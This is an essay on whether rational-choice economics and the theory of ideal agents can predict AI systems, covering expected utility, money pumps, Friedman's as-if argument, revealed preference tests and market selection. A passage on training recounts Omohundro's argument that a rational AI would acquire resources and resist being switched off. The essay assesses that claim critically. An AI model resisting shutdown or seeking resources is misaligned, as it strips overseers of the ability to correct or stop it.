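# Rational-choice economics as a precedent for predicting AI systems from the theory of ideal agents

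## The question and the ideas it rests on

Rational choice theory describes how an ideal agent would choose if it had settled preferences and consistent beliefs and could easily work out what follows from them. Economists use the theory to predict what shoppers will buy, what firms will charge and where share prices will settle, although no real shopper, manager or trader fits the description. They have argued since the 1950s about when this is justified.

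Some people who worry about advanced AI reason similarly. Developers train an AI system to score well on some measure, and these people think enough such training will remove any mistake an observer could notice. The system should then behave roughly like an ideal agent. If they are right, we can use the theory of ideal agents to predict something about systems that nobody has built yet. Both fields therefore need to know under what conditions the theory still predicts the behavior of real agents, which are not ideal.

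### Expected utility

Both debates centre on expected utility theory. A utility is a number that measures how much an agent wants an outcome. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For a 10% chance of $100, that is 10% of the utility of $100 plus 90% of the utility of getting nothing. A rational agent choosing between that chance and $5 for certain picks the option with the higher expected utility.

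Suppose one agent values every dollar equally, so $5 has a utility of 5 and $100 a utility of 100. The gamble has an expected utility of 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 0 = 10, which is more than 5, so this agent gambles. A second agent cares less about each extra dollar, and for her the utility of a sum is its square root. Now $5 has a utility of about 2.24 and $100 a utility of 10, so the gamble's expected utility is only 0.1 × 10 = 1 and she takes the $5. Both agents are fully rational under the theory. To predict which option someone will take, we therefore need to know not only that she maximizes expected utility but also what her utilities are, or at least some limit on what they could be.

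In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to work out an agent's utilities from its choices between lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the method with someone who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and one in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam. We offer her a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and adjust the odds until she likes it exactly as much as a guaranteed trip to Bangkok. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

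This only works if her preferences hang together. Von Neumann and Morgenstern put the requirement into four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one of them or likes both equally.
- Transitivity: an agent who likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, also likes C at least as much as A.
- Independence: an agent who likes B at least as much as A still does so if there is a fixed chance that some third prize, the same in both cases, will replace whichever one she picks.
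- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, then some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.

People have disputed all of these. Continuity looks wrong when A is death and C is ten dollars, since most people would say they would refuse such a gamble at any odds. But the same people would cross a road to pick up a $10 bill, which carries a small risk of death. People break independence in a well-known pair of choices devised by the French economist Maurice Allais.

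The theorem is that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if the agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. That function is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit, which are also what differ between the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

The result shows what follows from the axioms. Whether any person, firm or machine satisfies them is an empirical question, and an agent who does satisfy them need not have a utility function in her head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* relays an objection from several philosophers that if an agent can be described as maximizing expected utility, the same choices can also be described as those of someone whose beliefs break the laws of probability and who maximizes something else.

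The axioms also put no limit on what the agent wants. In *Revealed Rationality* (2026), the economist Isaiah Andrews points out that an AI model could satisfy every axiom, and so act on definite beliefs and goals, but that "both could be terrible".

Lastly, the theorem covers only lotteries with known probabilities, such as bets at a roulette table. Most decisions are more like a bet on a horse race, where the agent has to judge the probabilities herself. Leonard Savage covered these decisions in 1954 with a longer list of axioms, under which an agent's choices determine her probabilities as well as her utilities.

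### How incoherence costs money

One argument for obeying the axioms is that agents who break them can end up paying for nothing. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro described a traveller who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley, each strongly enough to pay $50 for the taxi. She starts in Palo Alto and rides to San Francisco, then to Berkeley, then back to Palo Alto. She has spent $150 and is where she began, with the same reasons to set off again. This is called a money pump. Every ride was an improvement by her own standards, but no utility function fits her preferences, because each city would need a higher number than the one before it all the way round the loop.

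*Consistencies as meta preferences* offers a sensible reply. A person who lives in Berkeley, works in San Francisco and spends weekends in San Jose constantly circles through the three cities, and there is nothing wrong with that. What she wants depends on the day, so San Jose on a Saturday and San Jose on a Monday are different outcomes.

That defence is fair, but it has a drawback, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* also discusses. With enough freedom in describing the options, one can make any pattern of choices consistent, and then the theory rules nothing out. To get predictions from it, one has to settle what counts as the same outcome before looking at the choices.

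A Dutch book exploits inconsistent beliefs in the way a money pump exploits inconsistent preferences. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, an agent has a degree of belief of 0.51 that a statement is true and also 0.51 that it is false. She will therefore pay 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the statement is true, and the same for a ticket worth $1 if it is false. A bookmaker sells her both for $1.02. Exactly one ticket pays out, so she loses two cents whether or not the statement is true. If her two degrees of belief had added up to less than 1, the bookmaker would have made a sure profit by buying the tickets from her instead.

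The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in general that an agent's stated probabilities are safe from every Dutch book if and only if they fit some probability distribution. Andrews uses this result to measure an agent's incoherence as the largest profit a bookmaker could guarantee per dollar staked. For the agent with the two tickets, that profit is one cent.

Both arguments describe a possible loss. The Dutch book requires a bookmaker who spots the inconsistency and an agent willing to trade at her stated prices. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an essay on why people apply this theory to advanced AI, concedes that offering to buy and sell bets at a single price is a bad idea in real life, because better-informed people will choose whichever side suits them. It treats the Dutch book as shorthand for a longer argument about agents who give up things they want. The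 traveller can lose without an adversary, just by taking taxis. But she loses nothing if she never has a reason to leave Palo Alto, and she may notice the problem after one lap.

### Three uses of one theory

People put expected utility theory to three different uses, and evidence against one use often leaves another standing.

The first role is normative, with the theory serving as a standard for how one should choose. The money pump belongs here because it gives the traveller a reason to sort out her preferences, whether or not she ever does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), an entry on the theory's rivals, still calls it the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, but sets out four serious challenges to it: infinite values, goods that may not be comparable, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk.

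Expected utility theory has done much worse as a description of how people choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017), researchers no longer generally accept it as adequate and have spent decades building and testing replacements. Even the more modest claim that people choose as if they maximized expected utility conflicts with the experimental evidence.

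The third use is prediction. A theory can be wrong about how people decide and still predict what they do, and economists often care only about aggregate behavior. For example, most of the people who trade a bond may misjudge its value, and its price may still be close to what ideal traders would set. Their errors might cancel out, a few careful traders might make money by correcting the errors, or the careless traders might lose their money and drop out. Each of these mechanisms depends on its own conditions and can fail.

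So laboratory experiments in which people break the axioms do not by themselves refute a prediction about a market. But a theory that predicts the market price correctly may be useless for predicting what any one trader will do next. This second point is more awkward for anyone who wants to borrow from economics, because predicting how a particular AI system will behave is usually more like predicting one trader than predicting a market.

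### Training, and what hangs on the inference

A neural network is a large mathematical function whose output depends on a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start training at more or less random values. A computer runs the network on some examples and scores the results. It then works out whether raising or lowering each parameter slightly would improve the score, moves all the parameters a little in the better direction, and repeats this an enormous number of times. For a language model, the first stage is pretraining, in which the score depends on how much probability the model gave to the words that came next in a huge collection of text. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model writes whole answers or carries out tasks, a person or a program grades the results, and the same kind of small changes to the parameters make high-scoring behavior more likely. Recent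 gains in ability come increasingly from training after pretraining, according to Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news story about the international scientific assessment of that name.

Neither stage of training normally includes a test of coherence. A model that predicts human writing well must be able to reproduce muddled human preferences. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, argue that language models look irrational in experiments because researchers judge them by measures other than the ones they were trained on. If training does make systems coherent, it must do so indirectly, through the lower scores that incoherence causes.

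Omohundro made an early argument of this kind about systems that redesign themselves. He contrasted them with a bird he once watched, which spent hours attacking its reflection in a car bumper every day for a month. Evolution had made the bird sensible only in situations its ancestors had met. A self-improving system, he argued, would search in advance for every situation in which it could waste resources, and would repair itself until it behaved like the rational agent of economics textbooks. He thought the textbook agent would describe such machines much better than it describes people. The economist Wim Naudé, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making* (2023), also thinks AI systems may come closer to this agent than humans do, though he stresses that limited computing power constrains them too. A network in ordinary training seems more like the bird, because training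 corrects mistakes only on the examples and tasks it includes.

Omohundro based an argument about AI risk on the theory of rational agents. He reasoned that, for almost any goal, such an agent does better if it uses its resources efficiently, stays in operation, acquires more resources and finds new ways to get what it wants. On this reasoning, a chess program would resist being switched off, even if its programmer had never considered the possibility, because it can't win games while it is off. The inference doesn't depend on how a particular machine works, so if it is sound, people could use it to learn of a danger before there was any machine to examine. If it is unsound, forecasts of this sort have to rest on evidence about particular systems and how developers train them. Those systems might still be dangerous, since an agent with inconsistent preferences can also do a lot of harm.

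People disagree about how much the mathematics supports any of this. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* makes a more careful claim than Omohundro's: if humans cannot see a powerful system defeating its own purposes, it will look to them like an agent with consistent probabilities and utilities. The essay states that its demonstrations are not proofs. *There are no coherence theorems*, a 2023 reply, disputes the stronger claim that any agent who fails to maximize expected utility must be needlessly giving something up. Economics also came up as evidence in a debate on the subject between Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two writers on AI risk.

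Tests on existing language models give the inference some support. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested models from several families on the four axioms and found that models that reason at length before answering satisfy them more often. One small model, Qwen3, chose between sure sums and gambles almost exactly according to their expected dollar value when it reasoned first. When the researchers prompted it to feel afraid, it almost never gambled, whatever the odds.

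Results for moral choices were more mixed. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) reports 60 sets of choices, 12 from each of five models, of which 36 fitted a single ranking of moral principles. For GPT-5.2, the most consistent model, 10 of the 12 sets did. Whether a model's choices fitted a ranking seemed to depend on the severity of the cases and the order of the options.

The most direct evidence comes from forecasting. Andrews cites an experiment in which reinforcement learning on the outcomes of forecasts also made a model's probabilities more consistent with one another, though nobody had trained it for consistency. Forecasting is a favorable case, however, because contradictory probabilities make forecasts less accurate and so lower the score that training improves. Training applies no similar pressure against inconsistencies that don't lower the score.

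## As-if rationality and what would count against it

Economists who predict real behavior from a theory of ideal agents usually defend the practice with an argument from Milton Friedman's 1953 essay *The Methodology of Positive Economics*. The essay addresses a dispute over the textbook theory that a firm expands its output until one more unit would cost as much to make as it would bring in. When the economist Richard Lester surveyed businessmen in the 1940s, they did not describe their decisions in anything like those terms, but Friedman thought the surveys were irrelevant.

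### Friedman's argument

Friedman held that economists build theories to predict facts that nobody has observed yet, and that they should judge a theory only on the kind of facts they built it to explain. Economists use the theory of the firm to predict prices and output, so those are the evidence for or against it, and a manager's account of his own thinking is almost worthless as a test.

His second premise is that the assumptions of a good theory are bound to be false as descriptions. A theory is valuable when it explains a lot by a little, so it has to leave out nearly everything about the situation. We should therefore ask only whether its assumptions are close enough for the purpose, not whether they are realistic, and we find that out by seeing whether the predictions come true. If he is right, testing the assumptions is the same as testing the predictions.

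Friedman's example from physics is the formula for the distance a body falls in a given time, which holds exactly in a vacuum. It also works very well for a compact ball dropped from a roof, even though the air pressure is about 15 pounds per square inch, but it fails badly for a feather. We have to drop objects to learn whether 15 is close enough to zero, the pressure in a vacuum, for the formula to work. Friedman considers a statement of where the formula works to be part of the hypothesis itself.

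Friedman illustrates the as-if claim by supposing that the leaves on a tree are arranged as if each one sought as much sunlight as it could get, knew the relevant physics and could move at once to any free spot. This correctly predicts that leaves are generally denser on the south side of a tree, but less so where something shades that side. Leaves don't know any physics, but this doesn't count against the hypothesis because it concerns only where they are.

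An expert billiard player, similarly, makes his shots as if he knew the formulas for the paths of the balls, could judge every angle by eye and could calculate almost instantly. If we ask how he does it, he may say that he just figures it out. We are confident in the prediction because he wouldn't be an expert if he couldn't somehow reach the same results as the formulas.

Friedman thought it a short step from there to the claim that firms behave as if they knew all their costs and the demand for their products and chose whatever maximized their expected returns. He gave two reasons. First, firms that come nowhere near maximizing their returns tend to lose money and close. Second, economists had applied the hypothesis to countless problems without finding it contradicted, though he admitted that this evidence was scattered and very hard to document.

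Friedman was right that people often describe their own decisions inaccurately, so a theory of how they choose can be correct even when it contradicts what they say. His critics mostly objected to the stronger conclusion that false assumptions never matter.

### What the critics said

In a discussion of Friedman's essay published by the American Economic Association in 1963, the philosopher Ernest Nagel pointed out that people call an assumption unrealistic for different reasons. It may leave things out, it may describe an idealized case such as a perfect vacuum, or it may simply be false. Leaving things out is not a defect, since every statement does so, but Friedman could not defend a false assumption by showing that omissions are harmless.

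Herbert Simon (1963), in *Problems of Methodology*, restated the theory of the firm as three propositions:

- X: businessmen want to maximize profits.
- Y: businessmen can and do work out which course of action maximizes profits.
- Z: prices and quantities in the market are at the levels that maximize the firms' profits.

Friedman held that a theory's assumptions may be false so long as the prediction drawn from them is true. Nagel and the economist Paul Samuelson had already replied that the truth of the prediction supports only the prediction itself, not the assumptions or any of their other consequences that don't follow from the prediction alone. Economists need those other consequences. For example, they use the assumptions to work out how much of a new tax firms will pass on to their customers, often before anyone can observe the answer. If managers don't calculate the best course,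 the truth of the original prediction gives no reason to trust that forecast.

Simon added that nobody had observed Z either. To check whether a firm's prices maximize its profits, an economist would have to know which prices would do so, and is no better placed to find out than the firm. For the same reason, he thought it didn't help to say that only profit maximizers survive, because we cannot tell which survivors are maximizers. But there was plenty of evidence about Y, and most of it showed that Y was false. Simon wanted economists to find out how managers really decide and to build a new theory of markets on that.

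He also explained why physicists can assume perfect vacuums. If real conditions are close enough to the assumptions, the conclusions will be approximately right, which he called the principle of continuity of approximation. On this view, we tolerate false assumptions only because nobody can calculate with all the facts, and it matters how false they are. But the principle is itself an assumption. In some systems a small departure from the ideal case has a large effect, so anyone who relies on continuity should have some reason to think their case isn't one of those.

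In *Why Look Under the Hood?* (1992), the philosopher Daniel Hausman identifies one faulty step in Friedman's argument. Even if a good theory is one that predicts well in its own field, it doesn't follow that checking those predictions is the only way to assess it. A good used car is one that drives safely, economically and comfortably, but a sensible buyer still looks under the hood, because a test drive samples only a little of how the car will perform. If we could observe all the car's future journeys, we wouldn't need a mechanic. We need one most when the car has broken down or when we want to take it somewhere new.

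Musgrave (1981), in *‘Unreal Assumptions’ in Economic Theory*, argued that Friedman had failed to distinguish three kinds of assumption. A negligibility assumption is a claim that some factor has a negligible effect on what we want to predict. A domain assumption is a claim about where the theory applies. A heuristic assumption is a simplification that makes the theory easier to develop and that the theorist may later remove.

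An economist who says "buyers are rational" may mean one of three things. She may mean that buyers make mistakes but the mistakes hardly affect the price. This is a negligibility assumption, and a survey showing that buyers make mistakes does not refute it. She may mean that her theory covers only markets where buyers make few mistakes. This is a domain assumption, and the same survey would show that the theory doesn't apply to the people surveyed. Or she may be starting with rational buyers because the mathematics is easier and intend to add the mistakes later, in which case she has not yet predicted anything about real buyers. Friedman's slogan that better theories have less realistic assumptions is most misleading for domain assumptions, because a theory that holds only under conditions that never occur is useless for prediction.

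People who predict the behavior of AI systems from the theory of ideal agents face the same choice of meanings. They can claim that a system's remaining inconsistencies won't affect whether it resists being switched off, but this is a negligibility claim and needs its own evidence. They can more safely claim that the theory applies only to systems with no such inconsistencies, but then someone has to show that a given system has none.

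### Conditions nobody has tried

Friedman's billiard player plays as if he solved the equations for each shot. On the ordinary tables where he has practised, a player who really solved them and one who played by feel would make the same shots, so we couldn't tell from those shots which player we were watching. Suppose somebody then swaps in heavier balls and a slower cloth. The player who solves the equations could put in the new numbers and carry on, but the one who plays by feel would miss until he had practised again. The as-if claim fits both players on the old table, but only the first on the new one.

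Friedman's hypothesis about leaves has the same problem. It implies that if a neighbor puts up a high fence, the leaves will rearrange themselves the same afternoon. But leaves grow where there is light, so the tree will fill out on its sunny side only slowly. Friedman admitted that his hypothesis worked only in some circumstances and that he did not know which. He guessed that the limits would depend on things like the soil and the kind of tree, and not on whether leaves can move. The fence example suggests he was wrong about movement, because how fast leaves can change position determines how long the hypothesis will fail after the light changes.

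So an as-if claim by itself summarizes past behavior and gives no reason to expect the same in new conditions. For that, we need to know what has kept the behavior close to the ideal and whether it will continue to. For the billiard player it was practice, which corrects only the kinds of shots he has had the chance to repeat. For firms, Friedman proposed that those that don't maximize fail.

Economists meet this difficulty whenever they forecast the effect of a new policy. *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an economist who wants to predict the effect of a sales tax from data on how customers react when firms change their prices. She cannot tell from this data whether customers would be more or less willing to accept a price increase if the government imposed it, though she might assume that they would react the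 same way to both.

Friedman conceded part of this. He wrote that a theory's success in explaining one class of facts should raise our confidence that it will explain another, but that it is much harder to say by how much, because that depends on how closely the two classes are related. This seriously limits the theory's use in forecasting advanced AI, because the most important forecasts are about systems and situations with no track record.

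### What utility maximization rules out

The claim that agents behave as if they maximize something is empty if it fits every possible behavior. People often object to the claim about AI on these grounds, saying that anything a system does maximizes some utility function. For shopping, at least, economists know exactly which behavior the claim rules out.

Suppose we record the prices a buyer faces on several occasions and the bundle of goods she buys each time. If she buys bundle A when bundle B would have cost no more, she reveals that she likes A at least as much as B. Economists call this a revealed preference for A over B, because they infer it from purchases alone. If she also reveals a preference for B over C, she reveals one for A over C through the chain. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) requires that if a buyer reveals a preference for A over B, directly or through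 a chain, she never buys B when A would have cost strictly less.

The economist Sydney Afriat published the main theorem in 1967, and Hal Varian restated it in terms of GARP in 1982. A buyer's purchases satisfy GARP if and only if there is a single utility function that each purchase maximizes within her budget. For every bundle, some slightly different bundle must have higher utility. Without that condition, any set of purchases would qualify, because a buyer who was indifferent between all bundles would maximize her utility whatever she bought.

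The smallest failure involves two purchases. For example, apples cost $2 and pears $1 in the first week, and the prices are swapped in the second. The buyer takes two apples and one pear in the first week, then one apple and two pears in the second.

| | Two apples and one pear | One apple and two pears |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1: apples $2, pears $1 | $5 (bought) | $4 |
| Week 2: apples $1, pears $2 | $4 | $5 (bought) |

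Each week she spent $5 when the other bundle would have cost $4. In the first week she bought the apple-heavy bundle, which revealed that she preferred it to the pear-heavy one. In the second week she bought the pear-heavy bundle, which revealed the opposite preference, so her choices violate the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP).

Afriat's proof reduces this to a set of inequalities. The purchases fit a utility function only if we can find a utility number for each bundle, and for each week a positive number λ for the value of an extra dollar, that satisfy them all. In any week, the utility of another bundle minus the utility of the one she bought can be at most λ times the difference in their cost that week. Let U₁ and U₂ be the utilities of the first and second weeks' bundles. The first week requires U₂ − U₁ ≤ λ₁(4 − 5), so U₂ must be smaller than U₁. The second requires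 U₁ − U₂ ≤ λ₂(4 − 5), so U₁ must be smaller than U₂, and no numbers satisfy both.

One could still call the buyer rational, as one could the commuter who circles through three cities, by supposing that an apple in the first week was a different good to her from an apple in the second. The test assumes they were the same good.

A buyer either passes or fails GARP, and she can fail over a few cents. Afriat therefore proposed a measure of how badly she fails, now usually called the critical cost efficiency index. We shrink every budget by the same factor and count a bundle as affordable only if it fits within the shrunken budget. The index is the largest factor at which the contradictions disappear, so a perfectly consistent buyer scores 1. In the example the index is 0.8, because 80% of $5 is $4, the cost of the bundle she turned down. At any higher factor, each bundle would still have cost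 less than the shrunken budget when she bought the other one. The economist Federico Echenique has criticized common interpretations of the index, and a score of 0.8 may not mean that she wasted a fifth of her money.

Another way to measure the failure is to calculate how much money a trader who foresaw the prices could make from her. In the first week he buys the pear-heavy bundle in the market for $4, and in the second he sells it to her for the $5 she is willing to pay. He also buys the apple-heavy bundle for $4 in the second week and sells it to her for $5 when the first week's prices return. He makes $2 on the $10 she spends, so her money pump index is 0.2.

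Both measures have flaws. As Andrews notes, the efficiency index can equal 1 for a buyer who violates GARP, if the bundle she turned down cost exactly as much as the one she chose. The money pump index avoids this problem, but it can jump when her purchases change only slightly.

GARP is also weaker than expected utility theory. Someone who divides her money among risky investments can satisfy GARP without maximizing expected utility for any set of probabilities. Andrews describes a stricter test of expected utility maximization, which Echenique and Kota Saito published in 2015.

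### Tests that almost anyone passes

A good GARP score means little unless the buyer could easily have got a bad one. Suppose prices stay the same, her income doubles, and she spends all her money both times. She could not have afforded the second bundle the first time, so her choices cannot contradict each other and she passes whatever she buys. Household spending data often look rather like this, because incomes change much more over the years than relative prices do.

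Even the apples and pears example is an easy test to pass. Suppose a buyer ignores what she wants and each week picks a random point on the line of bundles that cost exactly $5, with fractions of a fruit allowed. She violates GARP only if her first bundle falls in the third of the first week's line that would have cost less than $5 in the second week, and her second bundle falls in the third of the second week's line that would have cost less than $5 in the first. The chance of both is one in nine, so she passes eight times in nine.

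In 1987 the economist Stephen Bronars proposed using random buyers of this sort as a benchmark, so that researchers would know how often random choices fail on the same budgets before drawing any conclusion from the people who pass. In *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?* (2011), Timothy Beatty and Ian Crawford subtract the share of all possible choices that would pass from the share of real households that do. By this measure, a population of perfectly consistent buyers in the fruit example would score only one ninth. Beatty and Crawford found that nearly all the households in a Spanish panel passed, but nearly any pattern of spending would have passed on those budgets.

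Rationality fits more demanding data less well. Echenique, Sangmok Lee and Matthew Shum introduced the money pump index in 2011 and applied it to scanner records of the food that 494 American households bought at supermarkets over two years. About four-fifths of the households violated GARP. The violations were mostly small, with an index averaging around 6% of the spending involved, and the economists' statistical test did not reject rationality. This result is weaker support for rationality than it may seem, because the test allows for some error in the data, and a failure to reject is not evidence that the remaining violations were measurement errors.

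*Who Is (More) Rational?*, a 2014 paper by Syngjoo Choi and colleagues, reports an experiment in which a cross-section of more than a thousand Dutch adults each made 25 decisions about how to divide a budget between two accounts, knowing that only one would pay out and that each was equally likely to do so. The average efficiency index was about 0.88, far above what random choices would produce, and it varied widely from person to person. People whose index was one standard deviation higher lived in households with 15–19% more wealth, even after the researchers allowed for income, education and other differences. Consistency in the experiment may therefore reflect an ability that helps people manage their money, though the correlation doesn't establish that this ability made them richer.

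Even here, a person can choose consistently and still choose badly. Someone who always puts everything into the first account satisfies GARP perfectly, but whenever the second account is cheaper, she could have had an equal chance of a larger payment by putting everything there.

Language models do very well on tests of this type. Andrews reports a 2023 experiment in which GPT-3.5 divided budgets between two goods in four kinds of decision and averaged above 0.997 on the efficiency index, higher than people in comparable experiments. GPT-3.5 is weak by current standards, so a high score is not a sign of general ability. The budgets were also few and simple. In another experiment Andrews cites, models violated GARP considerably more often when told to act as a biotechnology expert or an economist.

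### How much of choice the theory predicts

Friedman would have judged the theory by how well it predicts. He held that there is no absolute standard of accuracy, and that we should compare a theory with its rivals and weigh any gain in accuracy against the resources needed to achieve it. With two large bodies of data, we can make this comparison for choices between gambles.

The raw error of a theory can mislead, because people differ and some of what they do is unpredictable from the facts we have. Fudenberg and colleagues therefore measure what they call completeness. They take a naive prediction and the best prediction that anyone could make from the same facts, and ask how much of the gap between them a theory closes:

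completeness = (naive error − theory's error) / (naive error − smallest possible error)

They applied this to 8,906 valuations by 179 Swiss students, who stated the sure sum they thought was as good as each of 50 lotteries. The naive prediction, that people value a lottery at its expected payout, had an average squared error of 103.81. The best possible prediction, the average valuation of each lottery, had an error of 65.58. Prospect theory, a psychological rival to expected utility in which people treat losses differently from gains and give probabilities the wrong weight, had an error of 68.43, which closed about 92% of the gap between the naive and best possible predictions.

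Fudenberg and colleagues did not fit expected utility theory to these data, but their other results limit how well it could have done. They repeated the calculation with expected-utility models as the naive prediction, using three standard utility functions and randomly chosen attitudes to risk. Prospect theory still closed at least 89% of the gap. That is possible only if all those expected-utility models had errors above about 90, which means none of them closed much more than a third of the original gap. A version with a more unusual utility function might do better.

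Expected utility looks much stronger in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021). Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues collected people's choices in 9,831 pairs of gambles, over 30 times as many as in any earlier dataset. They then had neural networks search for the best version of each theory. For expected utility, this meant finding the utility function that predicted choices best. They tested all the theories on pairs the networks had not seen. The figures below are the percentage of pairs in which each theory correctly predicted the gamble most people chose.

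| Theory | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Expected utility | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | 82.33% |
| A mixture of simple theories | 84.15% |
| Unconstrained neural network | 84.81% |

Flipping a coin would score 50%. If we treat the unconstrained network's performance as the upper limit, expected utility theory achieves about 90% of the possible improvement over a coin flip.

The two results, at most a third and about nine tenths, are compatible because the tasks and baselines differ. Predicting which of two gambles most people will prefer is much easier than predicting how much they value each one, and a theory that picks the preferred gamble is scored as fully correct even if it predicts a narrow majority and the actual majority is large. Expected value is also a far more accurate baseline than a coin flip, so it leaves less for expected utility to explain. The choice of problems matters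 too. Fudenberg and colleagues found that a leading model of how people play unfamiliar games had a completeness of 68% in one set of games and 97% in another.

By Friedman's standard, then, expected utility is a reasonable tool for guessing the more popular of two gambles. A gain of three percentage points may not justify training a neural network on thousands of choices. For predicting what people will pay, prospect theory does far better with only four adjustable numbers, so there is little excuse for using expected utility. Hsieh, Ke and colleagues (2025) found that some simple, easily interpreted models based on neural networks predict choices better than either theory.

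The experiment by Peterson and colleagues also gives some idea of what expected utility theory is missing. Their predictions improved most when they let the value of one gamble depend on the other gamble. Expected utility theory gives each option a value that doesn't depend on the alternatives, so no change to the utility function could capture this. The mixture in the table comes close to the unconstrained network by switching between two utility functions and two ways of weighting probabilities, depending on the pair of gambles. It also allows for people who choose a gamble that is worse than the other whatever happens. Some of those people may not have been paying attention, and failing to predict inattention is hardly a flaw in a theory of choice.

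### Using consistent buyers to predict inconsistent ones

A theory that is false of most people can still help to predict them, as Friedman claimed, and a recent experiment gives a rather direct example. Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, started with Chronos-2, a model that Amazon trained to forecast many kinds of time series. They trained it further on 50,000 artificial buyers, holding some out to check its progress. They generated each buyer's purchases at random, rejecting any that would have violated GARP. Afriat's theorem guarantees that every such buyer maximizes some utility function, so Aguiar and Kashaev didn't have to guess which functions are realistic.

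They then tested the model on 154 real people who had each divided 50 budgets among three risky investments in an earlier experiment. The model saw each person's first 35 choices and predicted the rest. The average distance between its predictions and the actual choices was 31% smaller than the original Chronos-2's for the next choice, and 17–18% smaller over the next five, ten or fifteen. Only 20 of the 154 people satisfied GARP over all their choices, so the training improved predictions for a group in which most people broke the rule it was based on.

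When the model predicted ten choices ahead, the extra training improved its forecasts for 121 people and worsened them for 33. The model was somewhat more accurate for people with a higher efficiency index, but the relation was too weak to predict whose forecasts would improve. The participants chose investments in a laboratory, at prices set by the experimenters, so the result may not apply to ordinary shopping.

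It is also unclear how much of the gain came from rationality. The artificial buyers were consistent, but they also spent exactly their budgets and faced prices that varied widely, and the original Chronos-2 may have seen little such data. Aguiar and Kashaev compare their model with the original and with random guesses that fit the budget. It would be more informative to compare it with a copy of Chronos-2 trained on artificial buyers who also spend their whole budgets but violate GARP. If that copy predicted people equally well, the model would have learned from the budgets and not from the buyers' consistency.

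## Market selection: whether better decision makers outlast worse ones

Friedman treated firms as if they maximized profit, partly because firms that fall far short of the maximum tend to lose money and close. Economists call this process market selection. If it works, economists don't need to know how managers think, because the firms that make the worst decisions will close. The scope of the argument depends on which firms close and how long that takes.

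### Firms that only have to make a profit

The economist Alchian (1950) made a version of the argument in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, three years before Friedman, and drew a weaker conclusion. He pointed out that a manager who cannot foresee the future has no way to pick the action that will turn out most profitable. Each action has a range of possible results, and the ranges overlap. If one action has a higher average profit and another has a smaller spread, it makes no sense to ask which one maximizes profit.

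Alchian therefore argued that a firm needs a profit to stay open, but that this profit can be far below the largest possible one and can come from luck as well as skill. The firm also only has to beat its actual competitors, so a firm can succeed even if every firm in the market performs poorly.

He imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has gas stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict that soon only the travelers on it will still be moving, because the rest will have run out of gas. If the stations move to another road, the traffic will move there too, even though no traveler has changed course.

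The same reasoning applies to a rise in wages. Suppose every businessman says in a survey that he has not changed the size of his workforce. Firms that happen to use few workers per machine now have lower costs than their rivals and a better chance of surviving, so the average surviving firm uses fewer workers than before. The economist correctly predicts the direction of the change even if no firm has responded to the higher wages.

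Alchian thought economists would go too far if they concluded that firms end up doing what they would have done with perfect foresight. Selection works only on what firms actually try. The economist Stephen Enke was more confident. He argued in 1951 that where firms compete hard, only those at or very near the optimum earn enough to survive (recounted in Blume and Easley, *Market Competition and Selection*, 2007). This may be right, but only if some firms have found the optimum in the first place.

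Long survival does not show good judgment either. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss a coin every second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops once both players have won the same number of tosses. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. Before we credit a century-old company with foresight, we need to know how many companies started when it did and what risks they took.

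Firms can also improve by copying one another or by trial and error, but Alchian didn't expect either to lead them to maximum profit. Copying spreads whatever successful firms have in common, including habits that had nothing to do with their success. A firm that uses trial and error and keeps only the changes that raise its profit may stop short of the maximum, because getting there can require changes that lower profit at first. And if the market changes between trials, the firm can't tell whether its new policy was an improvement.

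### Building the theory on selection itself

In 1952, Edith Penrose, an economist who studied how firms grow, attacked Alchian's comparison with biology. According to Levallois's *Why were biological analogies in economics "a bad thing"?*, she considered the conscious search for profit essential to any explanation of firms, and thought economists should discard an analogy that left it out. She also asked how economists could know what it takes to survive if businessmen did not.

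The wage example partly answers Penrose's question. To predict the effect of higher wages, an economist needs to know only which firms they hurt most, which is much easier than knowing how many workers each firm should employ. Penrose's other objection is harder to dismiss. Alchian never denied that managers have purposes, but a manager who wants a profit may change what the firm does long before it runs out of money. A theory based on selection alone will then get the timing of the change wrong.

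The economist Tjalling Koopmans argued in 1957 that if we believe firms maximize profits because of selection, we should assume selection itself and work out what follows. Selection may lead to profit maximization only in some circumstances. This is good advice for anyone who argues from selection, whether of firms by profits or of AI systems by training scores.

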